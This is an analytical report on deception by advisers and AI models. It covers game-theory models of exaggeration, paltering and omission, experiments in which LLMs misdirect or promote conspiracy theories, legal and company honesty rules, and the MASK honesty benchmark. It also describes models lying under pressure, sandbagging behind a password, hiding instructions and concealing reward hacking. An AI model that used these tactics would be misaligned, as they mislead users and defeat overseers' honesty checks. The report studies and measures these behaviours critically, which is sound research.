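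The adviser gains nothing from the exaggeration. The customer ends up at 60, as she would if the adviser told the truth and she believed it, and the adviser's weighted accuracy score is 0.005 lower. But if it told the truth while she continued to subtract ten, it would gain 0.005 in weighted accuracy and lose 0.01 in weighted commission. It therefore exaggerates so that she understands it correctly. By Ward and colleagues' test, the adviser still intends to influence her, but the belief it intends her to have is true.

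*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) proves that inflated language of this kind arises whenever a sender who wants to seem better than it is bears a cost that grows with the size of the lie. The cost might be a fine after an audit, the work of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying. Almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver adjusts for it, so she isn't systematically deceived. Kartik's example is a brokerage analyst who is under pressure to recommend the firm's clients but also earns more for accurate forecasts. The analyst exaggerates less as pay depends more on accuracy. When the cost of lying is very high, reports are close to the truth.

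The correction fails near the top of the scale. An adviser that believes 95 per cent can't say 105, so it has to give the same answer for several high estimates. If the customer initially considers all estimates equally likely, the adviser says "100 per cent" for every estimate above about 84. She knows this and takes "100 per cent" to mean about 92. She is therefore seven points too confident when the estimate is 85 and eight points too doubtful when it is 100.

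Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, use the same structure to study attacks such as feeding false satellite positions to a drone. They call states that the receiver can work out "undeceivable" and states that share a report "deceivable". In their numerical example, the sender has a bias of 1/8 and is penalized a tenth as much for a false report as for missing its target by the same amount. Their formula implies that a sender whose state is 0.2 reports about 0.78. The receiver recovers 0.2 exactly, so it isn't misled by the overstatement of 0.58. At a state of about 0.31, the report reaches its maximum of 1, so senders with higher states can't exaggerate further to set themselves apart. A sender whose state is 1 reports it truthfully, but the receiver can't distinguish that state from lower ones that produce the same report.

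### Penalising lies or penalising deception

A company or a regulator could penalise false words, false beliefs or both. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, compare these penalties in a model where the sender maximises

*u* = *P* − (*c*/2)(*r* − *s* − *x*)² − (*e*/2)(*P* − *m*)²

*P* is the receiver's estimate of the state after hearing the report *r*. The first term rewards the sender for raising that estimate. The second is the lying cost, which grows with the distance between the report and the literal truth, *s* + *x*. The third is the deception cost, which grows with the distance between the receiver's estimate and the sender's own estimate, *m*. This objective is also mixed, but it rewards the accuracy of the words and the accuracy of the resulting belief separately.

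Because language is imperfect, the literal truth, *s* + *x*, can differ from the underlying fact, *s*. Bertomeu and Cheynel call *x* language noise. On a résumé, *s* might be an applicant's ability and *s* + *x* the ability her grades suggest. If her grades overstate her ability, reporting them accurately is truthful but leaves an employer with too high an opinion of her.

They look for an outcome in which the receiver's estimate rises in a straight line with the report, by an amount β for each unit. This sensitivity solves

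−*e*β² + β(*eg* − *cD*) + *c* = 0

Here *g* is the reliability of the sender's own information, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the variance of the literal truth divided by the variance of the state (λ and Δ in Bertomeu and Cheynel). If the noise averages zero, the average overstatement is β/*c*, where the gain of β from a higher report balances the rising lying cost. The deception cost doesn't affect this average because the receiver's estimates are right on average.

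Suppose the applicant knows her ability exactly, so *g* = 1. If ability and noise both have a variance of 1, then *D* = 2. With a lying cost of *c* = 1, the equation becomes

*e*β² + (2 − *e*)β − 1 = 0

Without a deception cost, β is 1/2. With *e* = 2, the middle term disappears and β is √(1/2), or about 0.71. The share of the variance in ability that the employer learns is β(1 + β*e*)/(1 + β²*e*).

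| Deception cost *e* | Average overstatement | Share of the noise left in the report | Share of the variance the employer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

With no deception cost, the applicant reports what her grades suggest plus half a unit, and the employer can't separate her ability from luck in her grades. A deception cost gives her a reason to correct for the luck. Her report then reflects her ability more accurately, so the employer responds to it more strongly. That makes exaggeration more rewarding, so she exaggerates more.

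Raising *e* from 0 to 2 therefore reduces deception and increases lying. The employer's average squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.15, while the report's average squared distance from the literal truth rises from 0.25 to 0.79. An evaluator would conclude that the applicant had become less honest if they checked only the words, and more honest if they checked only the employer's beliefs.

A higher lying cost has the reverse effect. With *e* fixed at 2, raising *c* from 1 to 10 cuts the average overstatement from 0.71 to 0.05, but it also cuts the share of the variance in ability that the employer learns from 85 to 55 per cent. With no deception cost, the share stays at 50 per cent however high the lying cost is.

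When the lying cost is very small, with *c* = 0.1 and *e* = 2, the employer learns more than 99 per cent of the variance even though the average overstatement is about 9.5. As *c* approaches zero, the report reveals everything the sender knows and the overstatement grows without limit. At exactly zero, the sender has no reason to keep the report close to the truth and can communicate only which interval the true value lies in, as in cheap talk. Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking the limit literally, because a sender facing unlimited losses would refuse to speak.

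Bertomeu and Cheynel then ask which penalties would make the sender reveal nearly everything with the smallest expected loss. If lying and deception are penalized separately, the best combination is a very high deception cost and a moderate lying cost (*c* = 1 in the example). Even so, the sender's expected loss approaches 1, compared with 0.125 when there is no deception cost. A further penalty on reports that are both untruthful and deceptive can reduce this loss almost to zero. The formula for this joint penalty is sometimes negative, which would mean paying the sender, but they don't intend it as a literal payment scheme.

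US securities law combines the two approaches. Regulators can punish a company for a material misstatement even if no investor relied on it, but damages awarded at trial typically depend on the losses the misstatement caused.

These results depend on language noise. If words could express the state perfectly, a large enough lying cost would make the sender report it almost exactly, and truthful words would not conflict with accurate beliefs. The model also assumes normally distributed quantities, linear strategies and a scale with no upper limit, so the pooling that Kartik found at the top of the scale can't occur.

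The most important assumption for advice is that the receiver knows how much the sender gains from a higher estimate. In an extension, Bertomeu and Cheynel let this gain vary unpredictably. The receiver can then subtract only the average exaggeration, and the rest distorts her estimate. If the gain's mean and variance are both 1, and *c* = 1 with no deception cost, the share she learns falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Raising *c* to 10 recovers nearly all of the loss, so in this setting a penalty on false statements improves her beliefs.

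### Language models with a stated bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models with Crawford and Sobel's game. They told each model the state, the bias and both players' payoffs, then asked it to send one short message to the receiver. They logged 39,569 calls across five levels of bias from 0 to 0.12. To measure how much a message revealed, they divided the scale into 20 equal bins. The score runs from 0, when the message reveals nothing, to 1, when it identifies the correct bin. The pooled scores exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its answers.

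| Bias | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias. For example, a true number of 0.30 and a bias of 0.12 would give a report of 0.42. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of this sum. Adding a constant amount would hide no information about the true number, so the falling scores suggest that the models added the bias less consistently when it was larger, or that their reports reached the top of the scale.

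One version of the prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff, and another told it that accurate and honest communication was important. The messages were almost equally informative under both. That alone reveals little about honesty, because "0.30" and a predictable "0.42" get the same score. But the 99.5 per cent figure pools all three baseline prompts, including the one about honesty, so that prompt evidently didn't stop the models from adding a small bias.

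In a further test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four models built for extended reasoning then stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. This result doesn't prove that the reasoning models derived the answer, because the formula is standard and very likely appears in their training data.

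The first analysis of this test was badly wrong. It estimated what a receiver would learn by using a fitted program, called a decoder, to convert the first number in each message into an estimate of the state. This worked for messages such as "0.42" but failed once the models began to name intervals. The decoder treated "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on one scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the seven equilibrium intervals correctly in 80 per cent of its messages, but the analysis found only two intervals and gave it a score of 0.17.

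The researchers checked the text of each message against the true intervals without using a decoder. They also wrote a new decoder that treats each kind of message separately, which raised the score to 0.54. The messages were the same, and only the assumed listener had changed. Any measure of deception that depends on the listener's beliefs can fail in the same way if the assumed listener is wrong.

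The decoder in the main test is an ideal correcting listener. It learns from each model's past messages and the true states, so it can subtract a constant exaggeration. Against such a listener, the model gains nothing by adding its bias, but it would do worse by playing the equilibrium strategy. Telling the models the number of intervals raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can produce the strategic answer but don't tend to use it unprompted. They add that their experiment doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

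Another, less reassuring interpretation is that the models treated the listener as someone who would believe every figure. Adding exactly *b* is the best strategy against such a listener because it leads her to the response the sender wants. The prompts described the listener's payoff but didn't say whether she would correct for the bias, and the test can't distinguish a figure meant to be corrected from one meant to be believed.

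### Listeners who take the words at face value

Suppose a sender has a bias of 0.12 and always exaggerates by that amount. A listener who corrects for the exaggeration learns the state exactly. A naive listener who hears the same message overestimates the state by 0.12, except near the top of the scale. Her squared error is 0.0144, and the sender gets exactly what it wants. Under Sobel's definition, the sender has lied to both listeners but deceived only the naive one. The naive listener is still closer to the truth than a fully rational listener in the two-interval equilibrium, who hears only true statements but has an average squared error of 0.035.

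An adviser that speaks to many people at once will usually have both sophisticated and naive listeners. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) study a financial analyst who cares about the average response of a market with both types of investor. Sophisticated investors work out the analyst's real forecast from the exaggerated published figure, while naive ones take the figure at face value. The exaggeration is limited even without a penalty for lying, because a larger claim would lead naive investors to push the average response beyond what the analyst wants.

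For example, suppose the analyst wants the average investor to value a share at $12 more than it is worth. Sophisticated investors value it correctly, so the whole error must come from the naive ones. The analyst therefore overstates the value by $24 if half the investors are naive, and by $48 if a quarter are. The average error is $12 in both cases, but the second market contains less deception if we count the people misled and more if we measure how far each is misled.

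Kartik and colleagues define deception as inducing false beliefs and exploiting them. They point out that this can't happen in the standard model, where everyone corrects for bias. In that model, a bank would gain by separating its research from its investment business, because the conflict of interest only makes its forecasts less credible. If some investors are naive, the bank profits from deceiving them and may not separate the two voluntarily. A rule requiring the separation would protect the naive investors without harming the others, who weren't deceived.

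Real listeners don't all fit into these two groups. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites experiments in which some people gave biased messages too much weight and others discounted them too heavily.

Even a customer who is willing to discount an adviser's estimate can subtract the right amount only if she knows how large the adviser's bias is, which she can't learn from a warning that "this adviser may earn a commission". Suppose half of all advisers earn a commission and add ten points to their estimates, while the other half earn none and report honestly. If she can't tell which kind she has, and considers all estimates equally likely, she will take "70 per cent" to mean 65. That is five points too high if the adviser earns a commission, because its real estimate is 60, and five points too low if the adviser is honest.

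## Does a true but partly misleading statement count as deception?

A customer who suspects the adviser of inflating its figures can adjust them downward, but a true statement contains no inflated figure for her to adjust. Suppose the adviser's estimate of 60 per cent comes from two trials. The product worked for 18 of 20 people in a small trial and for 30 of 60 in a larger one, or 48 of 80 overall. If the customer doesn't know these results, the adviser can mislead her in several ways without saying anything false.

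An AI agent could palter, which means using true statements to create a false impression. "It worked for 18 of the 20 people in one trial" is accurate, but a customer who hears only this will probably expect a success rate of about 90 per cent.

The adviser could mislead by omission. Suppose the customer has already read about the small trial and says she expects a 90 per cent chance of success. If the adviser takes her order without mentioning the larger trial, it leaves uncorrected a false belief that it didn't create.

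A vague answer might also mislead the customer. "Many people have had excellent results" commits the adviser to very little, but an optimistic customer will assume a high figure.

The adviser could also keep the customer ignorant. Suppose a cheaper product works equally well, but she has never heard of it. She is about to open a page that compares the two products, and the adviser takes her to the checkout instead. She has no false belief about the cheaper product because she has no beliefs about it at all.

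If the company penalizes only inaccurate forecasts and false statements, these methods benefit the adviser more than exaggeration does. With a self-interest weight of 0.5 and the same commission as before, the ten-point exaggeration leaves the adviser only 0.005 better off. Quoting the small trial gains it 0.03 if the customer ends up at 90 per cent, and incurs no penalty. A customer who knew that the adviser always quotes the better of two trials could allow for this, but she would need to know both how many trials there were and how the adviser earns its money.

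### Must a deceiver create a false belief?

Paltering meets the traditional definition of deception, which applies whether or not the speaker's words are true. The adviser intentionally causes the customer to believe that the success rate is about 90 per cent, which it knows is false. Philosophers disagree more about speakers who leave someone without a true belief.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), count preventing someone from learning the truth as a kind of deception. Carson and Mahon reserve the word for causing false beliefs and treat the rest as withholding information or keeping someone in the dark. So the adviser that steers the customer away from the comparison page deceives her according to Chisholm and Feehan, but not according to Carson and Mahon.

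The narrower view has the advantage of not counting every secret as deception. A doctor who keeps one patient's diagnosis from another intentionally prevents someone from learning a truth, and few people would call that deceptive. But hiding evidence can be as deliberate as forging it and can lead to the same purchase. Measuring accuracy against the customer's earlier beliefs favors the narrower view, because keeping her ignorant doesn't make those beliefs less accurate.

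The two views may disagree about fewer cases than they seem to, because a person who lacks a fact often holds a related false belief. The customer at the checkout may assume that her adviser would have mentioned a cheaper product that works equally well. If she does, and the adviser relies on that assumption, it has deceived her even by the narrower definition. She would assume this if she thought the adviser was independent, but probably not if she thought it was a salesperson.

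Vague framing raises a different difficulty because it may not produce any definite belief. "Many people have had excellent results" might raise the customer's confidence from 50 to 75 per cent without convincing her of anything false. Fallis and Lewis list Chisholm and Feehan among the philosophers who think that shifting someone's confidence is enough for deception, as Marsili does in the lottery ticket case.

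Some recent definitions in AI research fall between the two views of withholding. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires an agent to lead its target intentionally to "form or keep" a belief that the agent thinks is false, and to do so for its own ends. Both definitions can cover the customer who keeps expecting 90 per cent, although it is debatable whether a silent adviser "leads" her to keep that belief. Neither covers the customer who has never heard of the cheaper product, unless she also holds a false belief that the adviser's silence helps maintain.

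*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a similar rule to grade AI responses. Withholding information counts as deceptive only if the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a "materially false impression". The verdict is yes or no, but the word "materially" requires the grader to decide how important the missing fact is, which is a matter of degree.

Two omissions can also look identical and differ only in purpose. *AVCORP* is a collection of dialogue from Avalon, a game in which players with secret roles try to work out who is on the evil side. Saad and colleagues sort 37 tactics by how the speaker treats the facts and what the speaker wants. They list "pragmatic silence" as cooperative, "omission to save face" as defensive and "strategic omission" as adversarial. They could tell these apart because they had assigned the roles and tactics themselves. An evaluator who sees only that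 the adviser didn't mention the larger trial has to infer why.

### Is misleading better than lying?

Many people think it is better to mislead someone with the truth than to lie to them. One argument is that the listener draws the false conclusion herself and so shares the responsibility for it. Another is that she can protect herself by asking a direct question, which doesn't work against a liar. If the adviser never says anything false, the customer can ask whether there were other trials and rely on the answer.

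The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is generally no better than lying. In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner with peanut oil. Frieda asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, and he truthfully answers that he didn't. George seems to have behaved no better than if he had used peanuts and lied. Saul does allow that a person's choice between lying and misleading can reveal something about their character.

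The example strongly counters the claim that listeners share the blame, since nobody would blame Frieda. It also weakens the argument about direct questions, because Frieda asked one and it didn't protect her. A speaker's commitment to literal truth helps only listeners who know exactly what to ask, and a customer who has never heard of a second trial may not think to ask about one. But a doctor or journalist who kept questioning the adviser could eventually get the real success rate, which would be impossible if the adviser were willing to lie.

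Murder is also an extreme case. If the difference between lying and misleading is small, it would be negligible next to the wrongness of killing someone, but it might still matter when a guest avoids saying what he thinks of the soup. People's judgments of deceptiveness seem to follow this pattern.

### How people judge misleading truths

The story of Mary, who told John that her former boyfriend had mononucleosis but didn't mention that she and the former boyfriend had been on a date, comes from a 1981 study by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay. They wrote short stories that varied whether the statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive. Readers then judged whether the character had lied, on a scale from very sure it wasn't a lie to very sure it was.

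The more of these elements a story contained, the more readily people called the statement a lie. The speaker's disbelief mattered most, then the intent to deceive, then actual falsity, according to a passage from the study quoted on hellog (2016), a Japanese blog about the history of English. The blog adds that people disagree about where lying begins but broadly agree on what a typical lie is and how far a given case departs from it. Mary's answer and the adviser's remark about the small trial contain only the intent to deceive, so both are far from a typical lie by this ranking.

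In a later experiment, nearly 80 per cent of participants called a dishonestly motivated true statement a lie, while only 10 per cent said the same of an honestly motivated false one. This fits the low rank of falsity, but it doesn't show that people regard paltering as lying. A dishonest speaker can say something true while believing it is false, as Sartre's prisoner did, whereas a palterer knows it is true.

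Other researchers asked native English speakers about deceptive presuppositions, which are claims that a sentence takes for granted instead of stating. For example, "You'll be surprised how quickly the pain stops" takes for granted that the pain will stop. People were less inclined to see a lie when the presupposition was weaker, and their judgments formed a continuous gradient instead of two groups.

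A smooth gradient in the averages doesn't prove that anyone thinks of lying as a matter of degree. If each person draws a sharp line in a different place, the share of people who say "lie" will still change gradually from case to case. Another problem is that Coleman and Kay's scale recorded how sure people were, and someone can be unsure whether Mary lied without thinking that she half lied.

Asking people directly how deceptive a message is raises another difficulty, because their ratings can reflect the harm it does as well as the kind of manipulation. In an experiment with 236 participants, communication researchers varied the kind of message and the seriousness of its consequences. People rated false messages as deceptive whatever the stakes, but they rated omissions as equally deceptive only when the consequences were serious. The researchers therefore questioned whether a single scale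 can measure degrees of deceptiveness.

Given this pattern, people would probably judge the adviser's silence about the larger trial as more deceptive for a heart drug than for a skin cream, even if the customer were equally misinformed in both cases. Such ratings may predict how angry customers will be, but an evaluator who weighted them by the stakes would count the stakes twice.

### AI systems that mislead with the truth

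*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) divides deception by AI systems into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", which covers technically true statements that mislead. It finds that existing benchmarks overwhelmingly target fabrication. Two experiments published in 2026 suggest what these benchmarks could miss.

In *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, Starace and Soule (2026) built a deceptive character for a text-based role-playing game. The players were also AI agents, run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Each had one of 36 profiles that combined a moral outlook with a motive, such as gaining wealth or exploring. A player could question the character before acting. For each answer, one model picked the action that would best suit a player with the *opposite* profile, and a second model made that action sound attractive to the real player.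 The researchers didn't ask either model to deceive anyone.

They classified 88.5 per cent of the character's 35,369 responses as misdirection (true statements with misleading emphasis), 10.5 per cent as fabrication and 1 per cent as failed outputs. A fact-checker would have objected to only about one response in ten. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) puts the share of misdirection at 95.8 per cent for what appears to be the same experiment. The lower figure is more credible because it comes with a count for each category and Starace's doctoral dissertation, *Which Truths to Tell* (2026), repeats it.

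Neither figure shows that language models prefer misdirection to lying. The design almost guaranteed this result, because it gave one model an action to promote and asked it to be persuasive, not to invent anything. Starace and Soule also credit safety training for the low rate of fabrication, but they didn't test a model without it. They define omission as a separate strategy but don't count it separately, so it is unclear how they classified responses that misled mainly by leaving something out. They describe the 88.5 per cent as a share of *successful* deceptions, but the counts include every response, and players took the recommended action only 61 per cent of the time.

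The deception had a modest effect. Players behaved consistently with their profiles in 39.3 per cent of games without the character and 32.0 per cent with it. Most of the drop came from players who wanted to explore, whose rate fell from 49.6 to 34.5 per cent. The declines for the other three motives were between 4 and 6 points and not statistically significant. The comparison group received no answers, so the experiment can't show how much worse the character's advice was than honest advice.

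The character also creates a problem for definitions based on intention. One model sincerely recommended an action for the profile it was given, and the other described that action persuasively. The system misled players because of how the researchers had connected the two models, so an evaluator who applied an honesty rule to each one separately might find nothing wrong. A company could build its adviser the same way, with one component choosing which trial to mention and another writing accurate sentences about it.

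In the second experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 American adults for four studies, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it. Participants then rated their belief again.

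In the first two studies, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. When arguing for the theory, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points, and the standard version raised it by 11.9. In the third study, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for the theory, which was still a statistically significant increase. When arguing against the theory, it lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before.

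The model was more persuasive with mostly true statements than the average of 4.6 points suggests. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to this change of sides. But these averages imply that belief rose by nearly 8 points when the model followed its instructions, so a little over half of the reduction in effect came from less persuasive arguments. By the researchers' own comparison, the truthful arguments had 64 per cent of the standard model's effect.

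Costello and colleagues describe what remained as paltering. The model appeared to emphasize suggestive facts, omit context and place true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Some of the effect could also have come from ordinary falsehoods, because the instruction only reduced the share of false claims from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. But belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims.

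The size of the reduction is uncertain for several reasons. The researchers didn't preregister the third study and call its results exploratory. They also recruited its participants separately, so people weren't randomly assigned to the truthful or the unconstrained model. Participants in the third study were about eleven years younger on average, though age didn't predict how easily the AI could persuade people. Another AI model checked the facts by scoring each claim separately, which can't detect a misleading selection of true claims. All participants had started out undecided, and they rated their belief immediately after the conversation.

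The fourth study used newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, and 40.7 per cent of its claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points, although 88.6 per cent of its claims were false. The models differed in other ways too, but the share of false claims was evidently a poor guide to how far each one misled people. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

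In both experiments, the researchers gave the AI system something to promote. They didn't test whether an adviser earning a commission would palter without instructions. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) raises this possibility with the example of an AI salesperson that might use half-truths to sell more. It also reports that lies of omission and lies of commission correspond to distinct patterns in a model's internal activity, which researchers can adjust separately. A detector trained only on false statements might therefore miss omissions.

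Complete silence is even easier to miss than a misleading statement. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* describes a simulation in which GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources and could talk freely. Their prompts did not mention deception. Agents with shared goals deceived one another in 28.65 per cent of their messages, compared with 21.65 per cent for agents with competing goals. But the competing agents also withdrew from communication and hoarded resources. If keeping others ignorant counts as deception, they may well have been more deceptive.

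### Where written rules draw the line

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a stricter standard than literal truth. Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, including by deliberately creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing. It should also generally avoid being deliberately vague, though it may openly decline to answer. Claude should volunteer relevant information by default, but other considerations can outweigh this, including the legitimate business reasons of the company that deploys it.

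Under this standard, an adviser that quotes only the small trial to mislead the customer breaks the rule, whether it shifts her belief by one point or thirty. Whether to mention the cheaper product is a matter of judgment, because someone has to weigh how useful the information is to her against the company's reasons for leaving it out.

OpenAI covers omissions more directly. Under the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, a model by default shouldn't mislead users by intentionally saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding of the truth. This rule combines a yes-or-no question about whether the model withheld something deliberately with a question of degree about whether the change would be material. The adviser that hides the comparison page could break this rule even though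 Carson and Mahon would say it hadn't deceived anyone.

Under US consumer law, whether a practice is deceptive depends on its effect rather than the seller's intention. The Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception defines a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. A true statement can therefore be deceptive, and so can an honest mistake. The verdict is yes or no, but likelihood, reasonableness and materiality all come in degrees. The number of people misled also matters, although misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough.

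The European Union's AI Act sets a higher threshold. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when these are meant to materially distort people's behavior, or do so in effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Using a deceptive technique is therefore not enough to trigger the ban, and most of the other conditions depend on degree. As Starace and colleagues point out, the Act also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, so researchers may build deceptive systems to study them.

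An adviser that quoted only the small trial to sell a skin cream would probably break the American rule but not the European one, because a wasted purchase is unlikely to count as significant harm. If it used the same words to persuade a patient to give up an effective heart drug, it could break both.

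## How do tests that give yes-or-no verdicts assess AI systems?

Most tests of honesty in language models check for false statements, not true but misleading ones. In many of them, researchers ask a model a question with nothing at stake and treat the answer as its belief. They then ask again after giving it a reason to answer differently, such as the role of a politician's press officer. If the second answer contradicts the first, they record a lie. Each verdict is yes or no, and the model's score depends on the share of cases in which it lied, so only the frequency of lying is a matter of degree.

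### The MASK benchmark

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a version of this test that several later studies reuse. They published 1,000 of their 1,500 cases and kept the rest private to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones. Each case concerns a fact that anyone can look up, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In one case, the model plays a politician's communications officer and must protect his reputation by any means necessary. Someone asks whether he committed voter fraud, as reports claim, and wants only a yes or no.

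To find out what the model believes, Ren and colleagues ask about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they conclude that the model has no belief about the fact, so nothing it says under pressure can be a lie. Another language model extracts the claim made in each answer. "All scientific evidence indicates" commits the speaker to a claim, but "some people say" doesn't. A program then compares the claims. If the model avoids the question under pressure, the answer counts as evasive, not as a lie.

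Their definition of lying requires the speaker to intend that the listener believe the statement, but they don't check each answer for this intent. Instead, they chose situations in which a false answer could plausibly deceive someone, such as a press statement or a grant proposal. They excluded omissions and obvious fiction.

The test measures accuracy separately, by comparing the model's belief with the truth. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 8 per cent, and says so under pressure, is honest but inaccurate. Ren and colleagues argue that developers had often presented tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, so models seemed more honest just because they knew more.

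Numerical answers need a margin of error, or a model that believes 11.4 per cent would count as lying if it said 11. According to Inspect Evals' *MASK*, the UK AI Security Institute's implementation of the benchmark, the original test widens the estimates by 5 per cent before comparing them. If both figures are widened, a belief of 60 becomes a range from 57 to 63, which overlaps with the range around any higher statement up to about 66.3. The adviser that believes 60 per cent would therefore count as honest if it said 63 or 65, but as lying if it said 70. Because the margin is a percentage of the figure, it allows larger slants on larger numbers. The adviser could say up to about 11 if it believed 10, and up to just over 99 if it believed 90.

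### What the MASK scores measure

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all now superseded. The table shows the results for five of them as percentages of all cases. The honesty score is 100 minus the share of lies. The last column is a different measure, calculated for this report from the same results. It excludes cases that were neither lies nor honest answers.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score | Honest share of clear answers |
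|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.0 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 33 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 18 |

The smallest model in the table has the best honesty score, mainly because it rarely gave an answer that could count as a lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same score, though Claude told the truth more than twice as often. Refusing to answer is certainly better than lying, but the score counts evasion and honesty the same way, so it can't show which one a developer has achieved.

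This also affects the best-known finding, that larger models are more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between the computing power used in training and the honesty score was −0.60, while the correlation with accuracy was 0.87. Small models often have no consistent beliefs, so they have fewer opportunities to lie. When Ren and colleagues excluded the cases where a model had no consistent belief, the correlation with honesty was weaker but still negative.

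They also gave each model the same prompt ten times and counted a case as a lie if the model lied even once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 26.6 to 42.1 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 44.5 to 63.0. If Claude had been equally likely to lie in every case, it would have lied at least once in about 95 per cent of cases. Its lying evidently depended much more on the situation than on chance, so the overall rate reflects the mix of cases as much as the model.

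The judge adds some error. On 150 examples, the automatic verdicts agreed with verdicts based on human labels 86.4 per cent of the time. In a separate check, the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been true. Its replies matched the test's verdicts in 83.6 per cent of clearly honest or dishonest cases.

Later scores vary with the implementation. Inspect Evals reports honesty scores of 62.9 for GPT-4o and 57.9 for GPT-4.1 on 300 cases. It quotes 60.1 and 51.1 for the same models from the public leaderboard in July 2025. Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, uses 500 private cases and groups models by statistically significant differences. Accuracy scores differ far more, with GPT-4o scoring 78.6 per cent in the original study and 43.5 per cent in Inspect Evals. Part of this gap is probably due to a fault that penalised the model for cases without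 any belief questions. The maintainers corrected it in April 2026.

Ren and colleagues also investigated why some models lie more than others. They measured how much each model preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as hiding a product defect from a client. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less often. The researchers suggest that a model lies when it values honesty less than its other goals. Such a model has mixed objectives, like the adviser. But the test records only whether the other goals outweigh honesty, so a model that is far from lying gets the same verdict as one that would lie for a slightly larger reward.

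### When the pressure comes from training

The method works only if the neutral question removes the reason to lie. In MASK, that reason is in the prompt, so the researchers can leave it out, but the adviser's reason comes from its training. If it has learned to add ten points to every estimate, it may well answer "70 per cent" to the neutral question too. The researchers would then record 70 per cent as its belief and conclude that it never lies.

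Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into a related problem when they trained models to lie on purpose. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, call a statement a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. They compared ways of making models more honest and of detecting their lies, using five settings. Two involved Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released:

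- The model answered cases from MASK.
- It answered multiple-choice questions from a user who seemed to be planning harm. The researchers kept only questions that it answered correctly in a neutral setting and incorrectly in this one. They also forced it to choose an option, since it would often have refused.

They gave the models in the other three settings extra training:

- One solved mathematics problems well only if the prompt contained a password.
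- Another followed encrypted instructions and denied that they existed.
- The last exploited flaws in the system that had scored its answers during training, and concealed this goal.

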